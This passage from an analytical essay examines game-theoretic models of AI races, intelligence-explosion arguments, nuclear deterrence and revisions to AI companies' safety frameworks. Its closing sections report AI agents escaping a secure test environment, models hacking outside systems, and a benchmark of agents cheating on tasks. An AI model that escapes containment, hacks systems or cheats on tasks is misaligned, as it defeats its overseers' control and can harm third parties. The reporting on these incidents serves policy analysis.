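The report also includes a version of the game with many rounds, and AGI may arrive in any of them. Until then, each country earns ordinary returns from its AI. If the prize outweighs the danger, the countries find it easier to hold back when AGI looks far off, provided that careful development earns more in the meantime. Each can also threaten to accelerate forever if the other cheats, but this threat weakens as AGI gets closer because fewer rounds remain to carry it out. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path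 to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND publication, analyzes a series of such games and also finds that existential risk could create conditions for cooperation if it accumulates.

### Tan's "suicide region"

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper first circulated in 2025, argues that a larger catastrophe would not deter anyone. Two players are able to deploy an AGI worth *V*. The first to do so, the leader, pays an investment cost *I*. With probability π the AGI is safe, and the follower gets a share *S* of its value. Otherwise both suffer a catastrophe of size *D*. The payoffs are:

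Leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

Follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

A player deploys when leading is better than following. Since (1 − π)*D* appears in both payoffs, it cancels, and the player deploys once *V* exceeds *I*/((1 − 2*S*)π). But the leader expects a net gain only if *V* exceeds (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/((1 − *S*)π). Tan calls the range between those two values the suicide region. There, a player deploys despite expecting a loss, because it expects to lose even more by following.

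Suppose that *I* is 1, the follower gets nothing and the AGI is 85 percent likely to be safe. A player will deploy once *V* passes about 1.2, whatever the value of *D*. Deploying makes sense on its own merits only when *V* is above 4.7 if *D* is 20, or above 18.8 if *D* is 100. A larger catastrophe therefore widens the suicide region without delaying deployment.

The result gets worse if each player believes its own AGI would be safer than its rival's. The catastrophe term *D* then no longer cancels out, and the more a player fears catastrophe, the sooner it deploys, to stop a rival it considers less careful from doing so. By the same formula, a player that believed its rival's AGI was safer would wait longer as *D* grew.

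Tan concludes that even a serious accident would not slow the race unless it changed the payoffs. One way to change them is to require developers to post a deposit, which they forfeit if they deploy without a safety certificate. The deposit would have to be 2*D*, which Tan admits nobody could pay. Another way is to share the prize. In the example with *D* = 20, guaranteeing the follower 43 percent of the prize would remove the suicide region.

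The weak point is the follower's payoff, which is based on the assumption that if one player holds back, the other deploys at the same moment and with the same risk. No player can choose an outcome in which nobody deploys yet. Safety improves with time in Tan's model, but players compare leading with following at a single moment, so they never weigh the benefit of both waiting. Tan defends this by saying the model describes a race already under way, in which each side takes the other's acceleration for granted.

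### Four strategic worlds

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach the opposite conclusion about deterrence. In their model, two states each choose to race to superintelligence or to pause. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. A catastrophe gives both states −*C*, where *C* can be far greater than 1. The chance of catastrophe is 15 percent if a racing state wins and zero if a pausing state wins.

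The word "pause" is a little misleading here, because a state can pause and still win. Even if both states pause, one of them eventually builds superintelligence safely and collects the prize. The choice is in effect between fast development and slow, careful development. A permanent ban would deny both states the prize, and the model doesn't include that loss.

Who wins depends on the capability gap, on who is racing, and on how uncertain the technology is. The combinations produce four "worlds":

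- In *Preemption*, both states race, because each fears the other's victory more than a catastrophe.
- In *Trust*, each state will pause if the other does and race if the other does. This is a coordination game.
- In *Subversion*, the leading state pauses even though its rival races. The laggard sees a chance to overtake and takes it.
- In *Safe Harmony*, both states pause because the danger outweighs anything they could gain by racing.

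The formulas in the paper's appendix give the thresholds for *C*. In a winner-takes-all race with little technological uncertainty (0.1 in the model), two equally capable states are in Preemption if *C* is below about 1.6, in Trust if it is between about 1.6 and 8.9, and in Safe Harmony above that. If uncertainty doubles, the two thresholds fall to 0.8 and 2.2, because a state that races can be less confident of winning. If uncertainty stays at 0.1 but the winner's advantage shrinks from 1 to 0.7, the thresholds fall to 0.8 and 5.9.

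The thresholds change when one state has a clear lead. If it would win 88 percent of the time when both behave alike, Preemption ends at about 1.4 and Subversion lasts until 3.6, where Safe Harmony begins. The leader becomes willing to pause quite early, but the laggard is the obstacle because it has little to lose by gambling.

Roussel and colleagues base the 15 percent on surveys. In one survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. The figure is a reasonable guess, but the surveys covered how AI would turn out overall, while the model depends on the difference between a race and a pause, which they did not measure. Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as harmful, citing open letters, polls, summits and new safety institutes. These show growing concern,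 but setting up an institute is a far smaller sacrifice for a state than giving up a lead.

### Why the two models disagree about deterrence

A simple example, invented for illustration, shows where the disagreement comes from. The winner gets 1, the loser gets 0, and a catastrophe gives both −*C*. Racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Two racers win equally often, as do two developers who both pause, and a lone racer always wins. One developer's expected payoffs are then:

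| | Its rival races | Its rival pauses |
|---|---|---|
| It races | 0.425 − 0.15*C* | 0.85 − 0.15*C* |
| It pauses | −0.15*C* | 0.5 |

If the rival races, the developer gains 0.425 by racing too. This gain does not depend on *C*, however severe the catastrophe, because the developer faces the same 15 percent risk either way. Tan's argument considers only this case.

If the rival pauses, the developer creates the risk by racing. It prefers to keep pausing when 0.5 ≥ 0.85 − 0.15*C*, or when *C* is at least about 2.33. Above that value, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable.

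Now suppose that a developer that pauses while its rival races still wins 20 percent of the time. When it wins, its careful system replaces the dangerous one, so the risk of catastrophe falls from 15 to 12 percent. The developer's expected payoff is 0.2 − 0.12*C* if it pauses and 0.425 − 0.15*C* if it races. Once *C* exceeds 7.5, it does better by pausing, even if it is certain that its rival will race.

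A larger catastrophe therefore deters a developer only if holding back makes the catastrophe less likely, which can happen because the rival holds back too or because the careful side might still win. Roussel and colleagues allow both possibilities, while Tan rules them out. Tan's assumption fits the last days of a close race, when a rival is about to deploy a similar system whatever anyone else does. It fits the preceding years less well, since developers can still see and respond to what others are doing.

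### Races in which players can respond

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model those responses directly. Two firms can change how fast they develop AI at any time, from a complete pause to a full race, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the more capable firm's AI is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. That risk grows or stays the same as the gap widens. Until a disaster happens, each firm earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's improves.

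If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high, mutual racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can instead keep pace with safety research. At intermediate levels of danger, both racing and pacing are equilibria. As in Tan's model, all the firms suffer the disaster, but here that can deter them from racing, because a leader that pauses stops the frontier from moving, and the follower adds no danger until it catches up.

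The danger may have to be substantial, though, before firms prefer to slow down. Suppose profits would grow by about 20 percent a year if both firms raced and by 10 percent if both kept pace with safety. The firms would prefer the slower pace only if racing carried a risk of disaster of roughly 10 percent a year. The threshold is this high partly because the firms count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms that cared about the wider harm would be more willing to slow down.

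They also find that firms have more trouble keeping to a safe pace if they can hide what their unreleased systems can do, because a firm that cheats can then build a larger lead before its rival reacts. This seems to contradict the 2013 model's result that ignorance is safer, but the teams in that model choose only once, so they can use what they know to judge how hard they need to race but not to enforce a bargain. When players meet repeatedly, each can hold back on condition that the other does, provided it can see what the other is doing. AI development takes years, so the newer result is probably the better guide for most of the race, though the older one could still apply in a final sprint.

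*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses illustrative numbers to model three companies moving from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the companies race, they take 18 months and run a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. If a common rule sets the pace that is best for the three together, they take 69 months and the risk is about 4 percent.

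Each company races partly because it wants commercial leadership and partly because it considers only its own share of the harm. Gan attributes 65 percent of the difference in risk to the contest for leadership if the risk at full speed is 75 percent, and 44 percent if it is 25 percent. A company that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule would, because its rivals slow down only partially.

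However, the 18 months and the 75 percent are assumptions that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then set the strength of the contest so that the companies would choose that speed, so the model can't predict how fast companies will race. The large benefit of slowing down also depends on how quickly safety research works. Gan assumes that one year of it removes almost two thirds of the danger at every later stage. If safety research were much less productive, a longer transition would help less, and it could add risk by leaving dangerous systems in use for longer.

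*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) applies similar methods to a pause between the United States and China. In its model, the two countries can sustain a pause for a limited time if monitoring is cheap enough, but it is also an equilibrium for both to race.

### What the models cannot settle

A few researchers have begun to test these models, and people don't always play as the equations predict. In the game that *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes, two companies move along a track, gaining 1 step for a safe move and 1.5 for an unsafe one, and each unsafe move adds to the risk that the winner suffers a setback. Language models adopted more extreme policies than people did. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) supports the idea that the greater danger comes from players who are behind. But in this kind of game a setback hits only the winner,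 so players risk their own prize and never the lives of bystanders. The experiments therefore can't be used to predict how anyone would behave if a catastrophe harmed everyone.

A model also cannot supply the probability of catastrophe, and its conclusions are very sensitive to it. In the illustration above, mutual pausing becomes stable at *C* = 2.33 if racing carries a 15 percent risk, but *C* has to be 9 if the risk is 5 percent and 49 if it is 1 percent. Two governments could agree completely on how terrible extinction would be and still be in different games, because one believes the engineers who say 15 percent and the other believes those who say 1 percent. In most of these models, both sides have the same beliefs. In practice, the more optimistic side would race, and the other would have to respond.

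When a game has two equilibria, the one the players reach depends on what they expect of each other, and those expectations depend on history, diplomacy and what the players can verify. The mathematics doesn't determine which equilibrium they will reach. This is a serious gap, because the dispute over whether to race is largely about cases where racing and restraint are both stable.

The models also represent each state or company as a single player with fixed aims. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that an American government has to think about the next election as well as China. A pause could help the country but hurt the party in power, or help an industry but ruin the company about to take the lead.

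The models show that self-interest need not drive rivals to race. Whether it does depends on how much the winner gains, how dangerous it is to rush, and whether one side's restraint affects the other. These are questions of fact, and the same equations can support racing or restraint depending on the answers.

A larger omission is that all these models treat every safe win as equally good. Whoever builds a safe system first gets a payoff of 1, even if that winner keeps control of its AI but no longer needs its own citizens.

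## Whether the first to build it would dominate the rest

In the models above, how hard the players race depends largely on how much better it is to win than to lose. In Tan's worked example, the follower gets nothing, which would be realistic if the first to build AGI gained a decisive strategic advantage. For Bostrom, as quoted by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, this means the leader's advantages must be enough for "complete world domination". Being richer than everyone else, or likely to win most wars, would not count.

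People who expect the first developer to dominate usually reason in four steps. First, AI takes over AI research and causes an intelligence explosion. Second, the first developer to have one pulls far ahead in technology. Third, its government turns that technology into military superiority. Fourth, that government becomes able to disarm its rivals, even those with nuclear weapons, before they retaliate. All four steps have to happen, so if each had a 70 percent chance given the ones before it, the whole sequence would have a 24 percent chance.

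### The case for an intelligence explosion

AI already does a good deal of AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic figures showing that AI wrote over 80 percent of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. The share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. If AI systems reached expert level at today's running costs, a single developer's computers could do the work of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that the leading companies now employ.

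More researchers don't guarantee faster progress, because people find the easy ideas first. Once AI does all the research, each improvement enlarges the AI workforce but makes the next improvement harder to find. Economists express the balance between these effects as a number *r*, the returns to research effort. If *r* is below 1, progress fades. If it is exactly 1, progress continues at the same rate, and if it is above 1, progress accelerates. Chan and colleagues report that Ho and Whitfill used historical data to estimate *r* at between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, the pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. But the data are limited and the model is simple.

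In Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, chip technology or chip production. They expect AI to take over the software loop first. It is also the quickest, because its main delay is training a new model, whereas producing more chips requires new factories. Rivals would have years to notice and respond to an intelligence explosion that needed factories, but one that needed only software could happen inside a single company.

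The newest evidence is OpenAI's record of its pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published the record, and *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed it for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The analysis found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

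The jump may have come mostly from human research whose gains arrived together. On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Kaplan (2026) also notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A sharp fall in loss shows that OpenAI's base models are improving faster, but it doesn't show that AI is the reason.

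METR has also estimated that AI progress at Anthropic is running at about twice the historical rate, though it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused roughly 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, revised the AI Futures Project's forecasts in response. They now think that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Before this update, even the most bullish of them gave it only even odds of arriving before 2029. They also see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

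One rough estimate about one company is weak evidence for such a large revision. A doubled pace also falls short of an explosion. Chan and colleagues judge that the gains from automation are not yet large enough to set one off, although newer systems are probably getting close.

### What could hold it back

*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) lists the philosopher David Thorstad among the sceptics who think the case relies on poorly supported premises. One is that growth will keep accelerating, and another concerns how much extra intelligence would achieve in practice.

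Computing power could also run short, because a million AI researchers would need chips to test their ideas. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone can produce an explosion if small experiments reliably predict what will work at large scale, but not if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models. They consider the question open and say that much of the data that would help answer it is held only by the companies.

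Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines another limit, the time that each round of improvement takes. Modellers often describe self-improvement with the equation

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*p*,

where *A* is the AI's capability and *k* is a constant. If *p* is 1, capability grows exponentially. If *p* is even slightly above 1, the curve becomes vertical at a certain date and capability goes to infinity. Hardly anyone expects that to happen literally, but some think the curve could fit for a while.

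The equation treats improvement as continuous, but in reality it happens in rounds: a model helps design its successor, somebody trains the successor, and only then can the successor help with the next one. Suppose that each round adds the square of the current capability. Starting from 1, capability goes to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806. If a round takes three months, that is a year of extremely fast growth, but the result is still finite. The curve can become vertical only if the length of the rounds shrinks towards zero. Ord gives an example from Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined computers that design faster computers. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the next takes one year and the one after that six months, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

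Ord thinks it very unlikely that rounds of self-improvement can become arbitrarily short. He finds it plausible that growth would accelerate for a time, settle into exponential growth much faster than today's, and eventually level off. In July 2026 he told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion. But he warns that even a steady tenfold speed-up, with no explosion in the mathematical sense, would fit a decade of progress into each year. It would also widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind.

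### How a faster pace stretches a lead

If the leader's AI started making research ten times as fast, and the AI of a rival six months behind did the same six months later, the leader would make five years' worth of progress at today's pace in between. Once the rival had also sped up, it would still be only six months behind by the calendar, but that gap would equal five years of progress at today's pace. With a twofold speed-up, about what METR estimated for Anthropic, the gap would be one year.

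It isn't clear how far ahead a leader would need to be to dominate the rest. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI advancing through numbered capability levels. They think a leader may need to be many levels ahead, say at level 30 when its rivals are at level 15, whereas people who favour racing seem to assume that at some level AI can overpower everything below it, including AI just one level down. If a level is a year of progress at today's pace, a tenfold speed-up would put the leader five levels ahead of a rival that started six months behind. A fifteen-level gap would require a thirtyfold speed-up, or a rival that started eighteen months behind. So even a dramatic acceleration might not be enough if the race was close when the acceleration began.

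### Theft, distillation and open weights

A rival can catch up without repeating the leader's research. It can steal the leader's model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the finished model. It can distil the leader's model by asking it many questions and training its own model on the answers. It can also build on an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download.

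A rival can gain the most at once through theft. A widely used security scale has five levels, and only the highest protects against the best efforts of a well-resourced state. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at level 2 or 3 and thought it very unlikely that a few months of quick fixes could raise them to 4 or 5. In his chapter of the RAND volume, Brundage mentions a reported hack of OpenAI in 2023 and the reported theft of trade secrets from Google in 2024.

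Even without theft, followers have an advantage. Each further gain takes more data and computing power than the last, so advancing the frontier is harder than catching up with it. Better algorithms could weaken that advantage, however, if each new system finds ways to train the next one more cheaply.

A copied model also goes out of date. If the leader is advancing at ten times today's pace, a thief who needs a month to get the stolen model running falls behind by what would be ten months of progress today. Distillation and open weights help rivals only if the leader or someone else gives outsiders access. Chan and colleagues point out that companies first use their research systems internally, and in an intelligence explosion a leader would have good reasons to keep them internal. Comparisons between American and Chinese models, or between closed and open ones, can therefore understate the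 leader's advantage, because they cover only released models.

Stealing the leader's AI also doesn't give a rival the leader's chips. In one version of the model Ord discusses, the amount of AI research labour equals computing power multiplied by the AI's efficiency. A rival that steals the leader's AI but has a tenth of its computing power can therefore run only a tenth as many AI researchers. If researchers never duplicate one another's work, the rival progresses a tenth as fast as the leader. If they duplicate so much that the pace rises only with the square root of their number, it progresses about a third as fast.

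Chip controls, which restrict the sale of advanced chips to a rival, therefore protect a part of the lead that espionage can't erase. They also lengthen the ordinary lag. If better algorithms keep halving the computing power needed for a given result every eight months, as in the estimate Carlsmith cites, a rival with equally good algorithms and half the leader's computing power gets the same result eight months later, and one with a quarter gets it sixteen months later.

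But rivals can partly evade the controls. Brundage notes that one country can operate a data centre in another, and he cites a 2025 report that Chinese companies flew suitcases of hard drives abroad to get around American limits. China may also make more of its own chips over time. Controls are more likely to delay a determined rival than to stop it, though a delay matters more when progress is fast.

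### From better AI to a stronger army

Ding and Dafoe (2023), as summarised by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, studied earlier general-purpose technologies and think it rather unlikely that a state could quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance. Military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons. A state with the world's best drone designs could still wait years for factories to produce the drones.

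James Fearon makes a similar argument in his chapter of the RAND volume. If AGI works out how to make drone swarms fight extremely well, somebody still has to set up production and make thousands of small decisions, and an army has to learn to use the swarms. The people involved want different things, and each knows things that the others don't. Fearon thinks the largest military gains may go to whichever country uses AGI to make its arms industry far more efficient, which probably depends more on its government and society than on its AI. He also guesses that better surveillance and targeting would favour defenders, because attackers have to cross ground and expose themselves.

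Cyberattacks are the clearest exception, since they need no factories. Chan and colleagues say a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one in cyberspace. Fearon accepts that a state would gain a lot, at least in the short run, if its AI could remove every intruder from its own networks while disabling the enemy's command systems. If both sides had similar tools, he expects each would doubt its own systems and be a little less willing to start a war.

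### Disarming a nuclear power

Fearon argues that nuclear weapons would protect a country from conquest even by a rival that AGI had made enormously rich, unless the rival could destroy those weapons in a single strike or build a nearly perfect defence against them. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a minuscule economy, yet Fearon considers it quite secure against invasion because its nuclear weapons could still destroy cities even if its army lost. The United States has thousands more warheads but has not been able to make North Korea give up its own.

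A disarming strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons almost simultaneously, and nobody could rehearse it. If a state has 100 hidden weapons and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one survives. At 99.9 percent, the chance is still almost 10 percent. These figures assume that the weapons survive or fail independently, but a cyberattack on the command system could disable them all at once. Fearon therefore recommends isolating such systems from outside networks much more rigorously and using paper code tables.

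The defender can also keep making the attacker's job harder, even without AGI of its own. It can build decoys, or move missile submarines into large lakes where enemy ships can't hunt them. Against a missile shield, it can use missiles that change course unpredictably, or smuggle bombs into the attacker's country in advance. American work on missile defence is apparently part of the reason Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile defence could stop. Fearon acknowledges that some of these measures would themselves be dangerous. He has no answer to an AI that could quickly brainwash or blackmail the people in charge of the weapons, but suspects there would then be bigger problems than nuclear deterrence.

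Others think a sufficiently advanced AI would invent something that defeats every defence. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* treats such a "wonder weapon" as a possibility and quotes a comparison with the conquistadors' advantage over the Aztecs. However, the Aztecs had no way to destroy Spanish cities, so the comparison fits poorly with a rival that has nuclear weapons.

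The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) objects more specifically that, by the mid-2030s, AI could cut the cost of developing and manufacturing military hardware by a factor of ten. The leading country could then quickly build what it needs for a disarming strike, while countries with weaker AI struggled to build countermeasures in time. This weakens Fearon's case, which depends on defenders having time to adapt. But a defender needs only a few weapons to survive, so the attacker has to find nearly all of them, and the defender can begin hiding them now. Fearon's argument is therefore strongest for a nuclear power that starts hiding its weapons early.

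The argument from nuclear deterrence is much weaker for countries with neither nuclear weapons nor an ally willing to use them. The leader in AI might dominate many of these countries while leaving the other nuclear powers alone. That would fall short of Bostrom's definition but would still be bad for the countries it dominated. Nuclear weapons also can't protect a government against a company or faction in its own capital that has better AI than it does.

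### Racing for a prize that may not exist

A government can decide to race even if it doubts that the winner would dominate the rest. Suppose it puts the chance of a decisive advantage at 10 percent, counts being dominated as a loss of 100, and thinks racing would raise its chance of coming first by 20 percentage points. The expected benefit of racing is then 2 (0.1 × 0.2 × 100), which may exceed the financial cost. But if a catastrophe also counts as a loss of 100, racing is no longer worthwhile once it raises the chance of one by more than two percentage points. A government that leaves catastrophe out of this calculation may race even when the added risk outweighs the benefit.

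The leader's rivals can see its spending and secrecy but not that doubt, so they have to consider what would happen if it succeeded. For this reason, Rendall and colleagues think the mere possibility of taking over the world could set off an intense security dilemma.

Evidence may not correct a false belief in time. Ord shows that, without strong assumptions, measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because the outcome depends on how returns behave later. If progress is slow this year, a believer can still reply that the acceleration has yet to begin. More openness might help a little. Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures, even though they show competitors where the company stands, because he thought shared safety measures were more urgent. Such figures could calm a rival that had imagined something worse, but a chart showing a sevenfold acceleration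 could just as easily alarm it.

The Institute for Law & AI argues that winning the race would be worth little whether or not AGI undermines nuclear deterrence. If deterrence holds, the winner won't rule the world, and if AGI undermines it, international security is gravely threatened whoever wins. A government that accepts this argument has a strong reason to want nobody to race, but if it expects deterrence to fail anyway, it may still prefer to have the better AI.

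## What competition has done to safety at AI companies

If racing crowds out safety, we would expect companies to drop precautions that their rivals don't share. Their safety frameworks are one place to check. Each company's framework sets out which capabilities would make a model dangerous and what protections the company will have before building or releasing such a model. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with a framework, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Each company writes its own framework and can rewrite it, so comparing successive versions shows which promises it has dropped or weakened.

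### Clauses about rivals

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The commitment did not depend on what other companies did.

Anthropic dropped that promise in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. An Anthropic executive told TIME, as quoted by Semafor, that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing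 ahead".

Anthropic's decision to give up the promise is the strongest piece of evidence that competition has weakened a safeguard, because the company itself names competition as the reason. Two things weaken this evidence. Anthropic acted in anticipation of a situation it fears but says "has not yet arisen", and a company that simply wanted to keep selling would have an obvious motive to blame its rivals.

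Anthropic's policy now separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The gap is widest for AI that can automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that any company with such a system protect it against even the best-resourced states, which would probably require level 4 on the five-level security scale. Anthropic itself promises to complete ambitious security research projects and to provide better logging, alignment tests and outside review.

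An appendix lists what Anthropic will do depending on its competitors. If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and clearly no rival will soon have one, it will delay as long as necessary to show that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If every rival with such a model can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will match them, delaying if necessary until it can. It doesn't promise to delay in a close race against a rival that is careless, or whose care it can't confirm, though it says it would "strongly consider" pausing. In April 2026 it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit.

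In terms of the game-theoretic models, Anthropic has promised to play a coordination game, in which it will hold back if the others do. This strategy is reasonable, but it depends on knowing what the others are doing, and Anthropic admits that in many cases it will not have enough information to tell.

These commitments may matter soon. A model counts as "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled, probably in part because of automated research. METR roughly estimates that progress at Anthropic is already about twice as fast as the historical rate. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that AI does not meet the second condition if it only keeps progress from slowing.

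Anthropic has loosened other terms without mentioning rivals. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had forced staff to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones. In March 2025 it stopped promising to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. In May 2025 it stopped requiring one of its security standards to withstand sophisticated insiders, arguing that the dangers in question did not depend much on theft by employees. Each reason is plausible on its own, and none of these changes is good evidence about competition.

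The 2026 rewrite also added requirements that Anthropic publish regular risk reports and have outsiders review some of them. The company grades itself publicly against a list of safety goals. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it met one of these goals, an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons safeguards, almost three months early.

In April 2025, OpenAI announced that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly admit that it was making an adjustment, judge that the change did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this clause. They had a point, because the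 clause ties OpenAI's precautions to those of its least careful serious competitor, even if OpenAI must stay somewhat above that level. But the duty to announce any adjustment is a real restraint, because it would let outsiders see when OpenAI used the clause. In May 2026, OpenAI said the framework containing the clause was still the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

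Google DeepMind takes rivals into account differently. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 of 17 April, allows the company to consider what other public models can do when it decides whether a release is acceptable. The rationale is that if those models are similarly capable and have few protections, Google's own release probably adds little risk. The company may also accept the same level of security that others apply to similar models.

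The reasoning about added risk is sound for one release at a time, because someone who can already get instructions for a weapon from one chatbot gains little from a second. But the first careless release lowers the standard for everyone after it. The reasoning would also fail for loss of control, since a second system that escapes is an additional danger however many others have already escaped. Google seems to recognise this, because it lists rivals' models as a consideration only for misuse, not for AI that automates research. The comparison of security levels applies to both.

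*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside assessment, finds the new version of the framework better overall. Its main criticism is that the framework still relies on Google's internal judgment, with little outside accountability.

### Shorter tests, ignored warnings and a resignation

Evidence about what companies do is harder to get than evidence about what they write. In April 2025 The Decoder noted reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since it released GPT-4 in 2023. That fits the crowding-out argument, but OpenAI was also moving towards faster, automated tests, so the shorter reviews were not necessarily less thorough. Fortune reported that in the same month OpenAI stopped requiring tests of its models' ability to spread disinformation. Neither account shows that a rival's product prompted the change.

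A more serious case came to light on 29 September 2026, when the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Real harm followed their decision to press on. The executives may have feared falling behind, or they may have thought the warnings were wrong.

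Anthropic has disclosed much smaller lapses of its own. In 2024 it admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities (Anthropic, 2026). These disclosures show that the company is at least keeping track of its lapses, although it also chose which ones to report.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 drew far more attention. Coxon said that the people building these systems "earnestly believe" they could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance above 10 percent within ten years. These statements show that some insiders think the danger is very large. They provide little evidence about whether rivalry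 causes it, since a person could believe the same about a company with no competitors.

In a July 2026 statement, high-ranking employees at several leading AI companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). This is testimony from people close to the decisions. But they were also asking governments to support a global slowdown, so they had a reason to stress that no company could slow down alone.

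### Precautions that survived competition

Companies have also made sacrifices that their rivals did not force on them. The Chinese developer Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model, released in October 2026. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. Moonshot did this while competing with better-funded American companies, but it kept more than four fifths of the gain over its previous model, which had scored 33 percent.

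Anthropic sells its most capable model in two versions. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, it announced in November 2026 that the generally available version would have strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in those fields could apply for the other. Anthropic loses some customers this way, but it also protects itself from the scandal of a misused model. OpenAI has gone further. Fortune reported on 26 September 2026 that the company's agents had again escaped a secure test environment and that it was pausing training for a second time. This shows that a company can sometimes slow down without its competitors doing the same, though a short pause after an embarrassing failure is easier than a long, preventive one.

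Models built under similar competitive pressure behave differently, which suggests that competition does not largely determine how safe a model is. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company published in December 2026, measures how often AI agents cheat on tasks across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 percent, and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9 percent. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. Both Google models faced the same rivals, so the difference between them must come largely from something else, such as how Google trained each one or how much effort it spent on a cheaper product. Cheating on tasks is only one part of safety, however, and OpenAI's agents had escaped twice even though its model had the lowest cheating rate.

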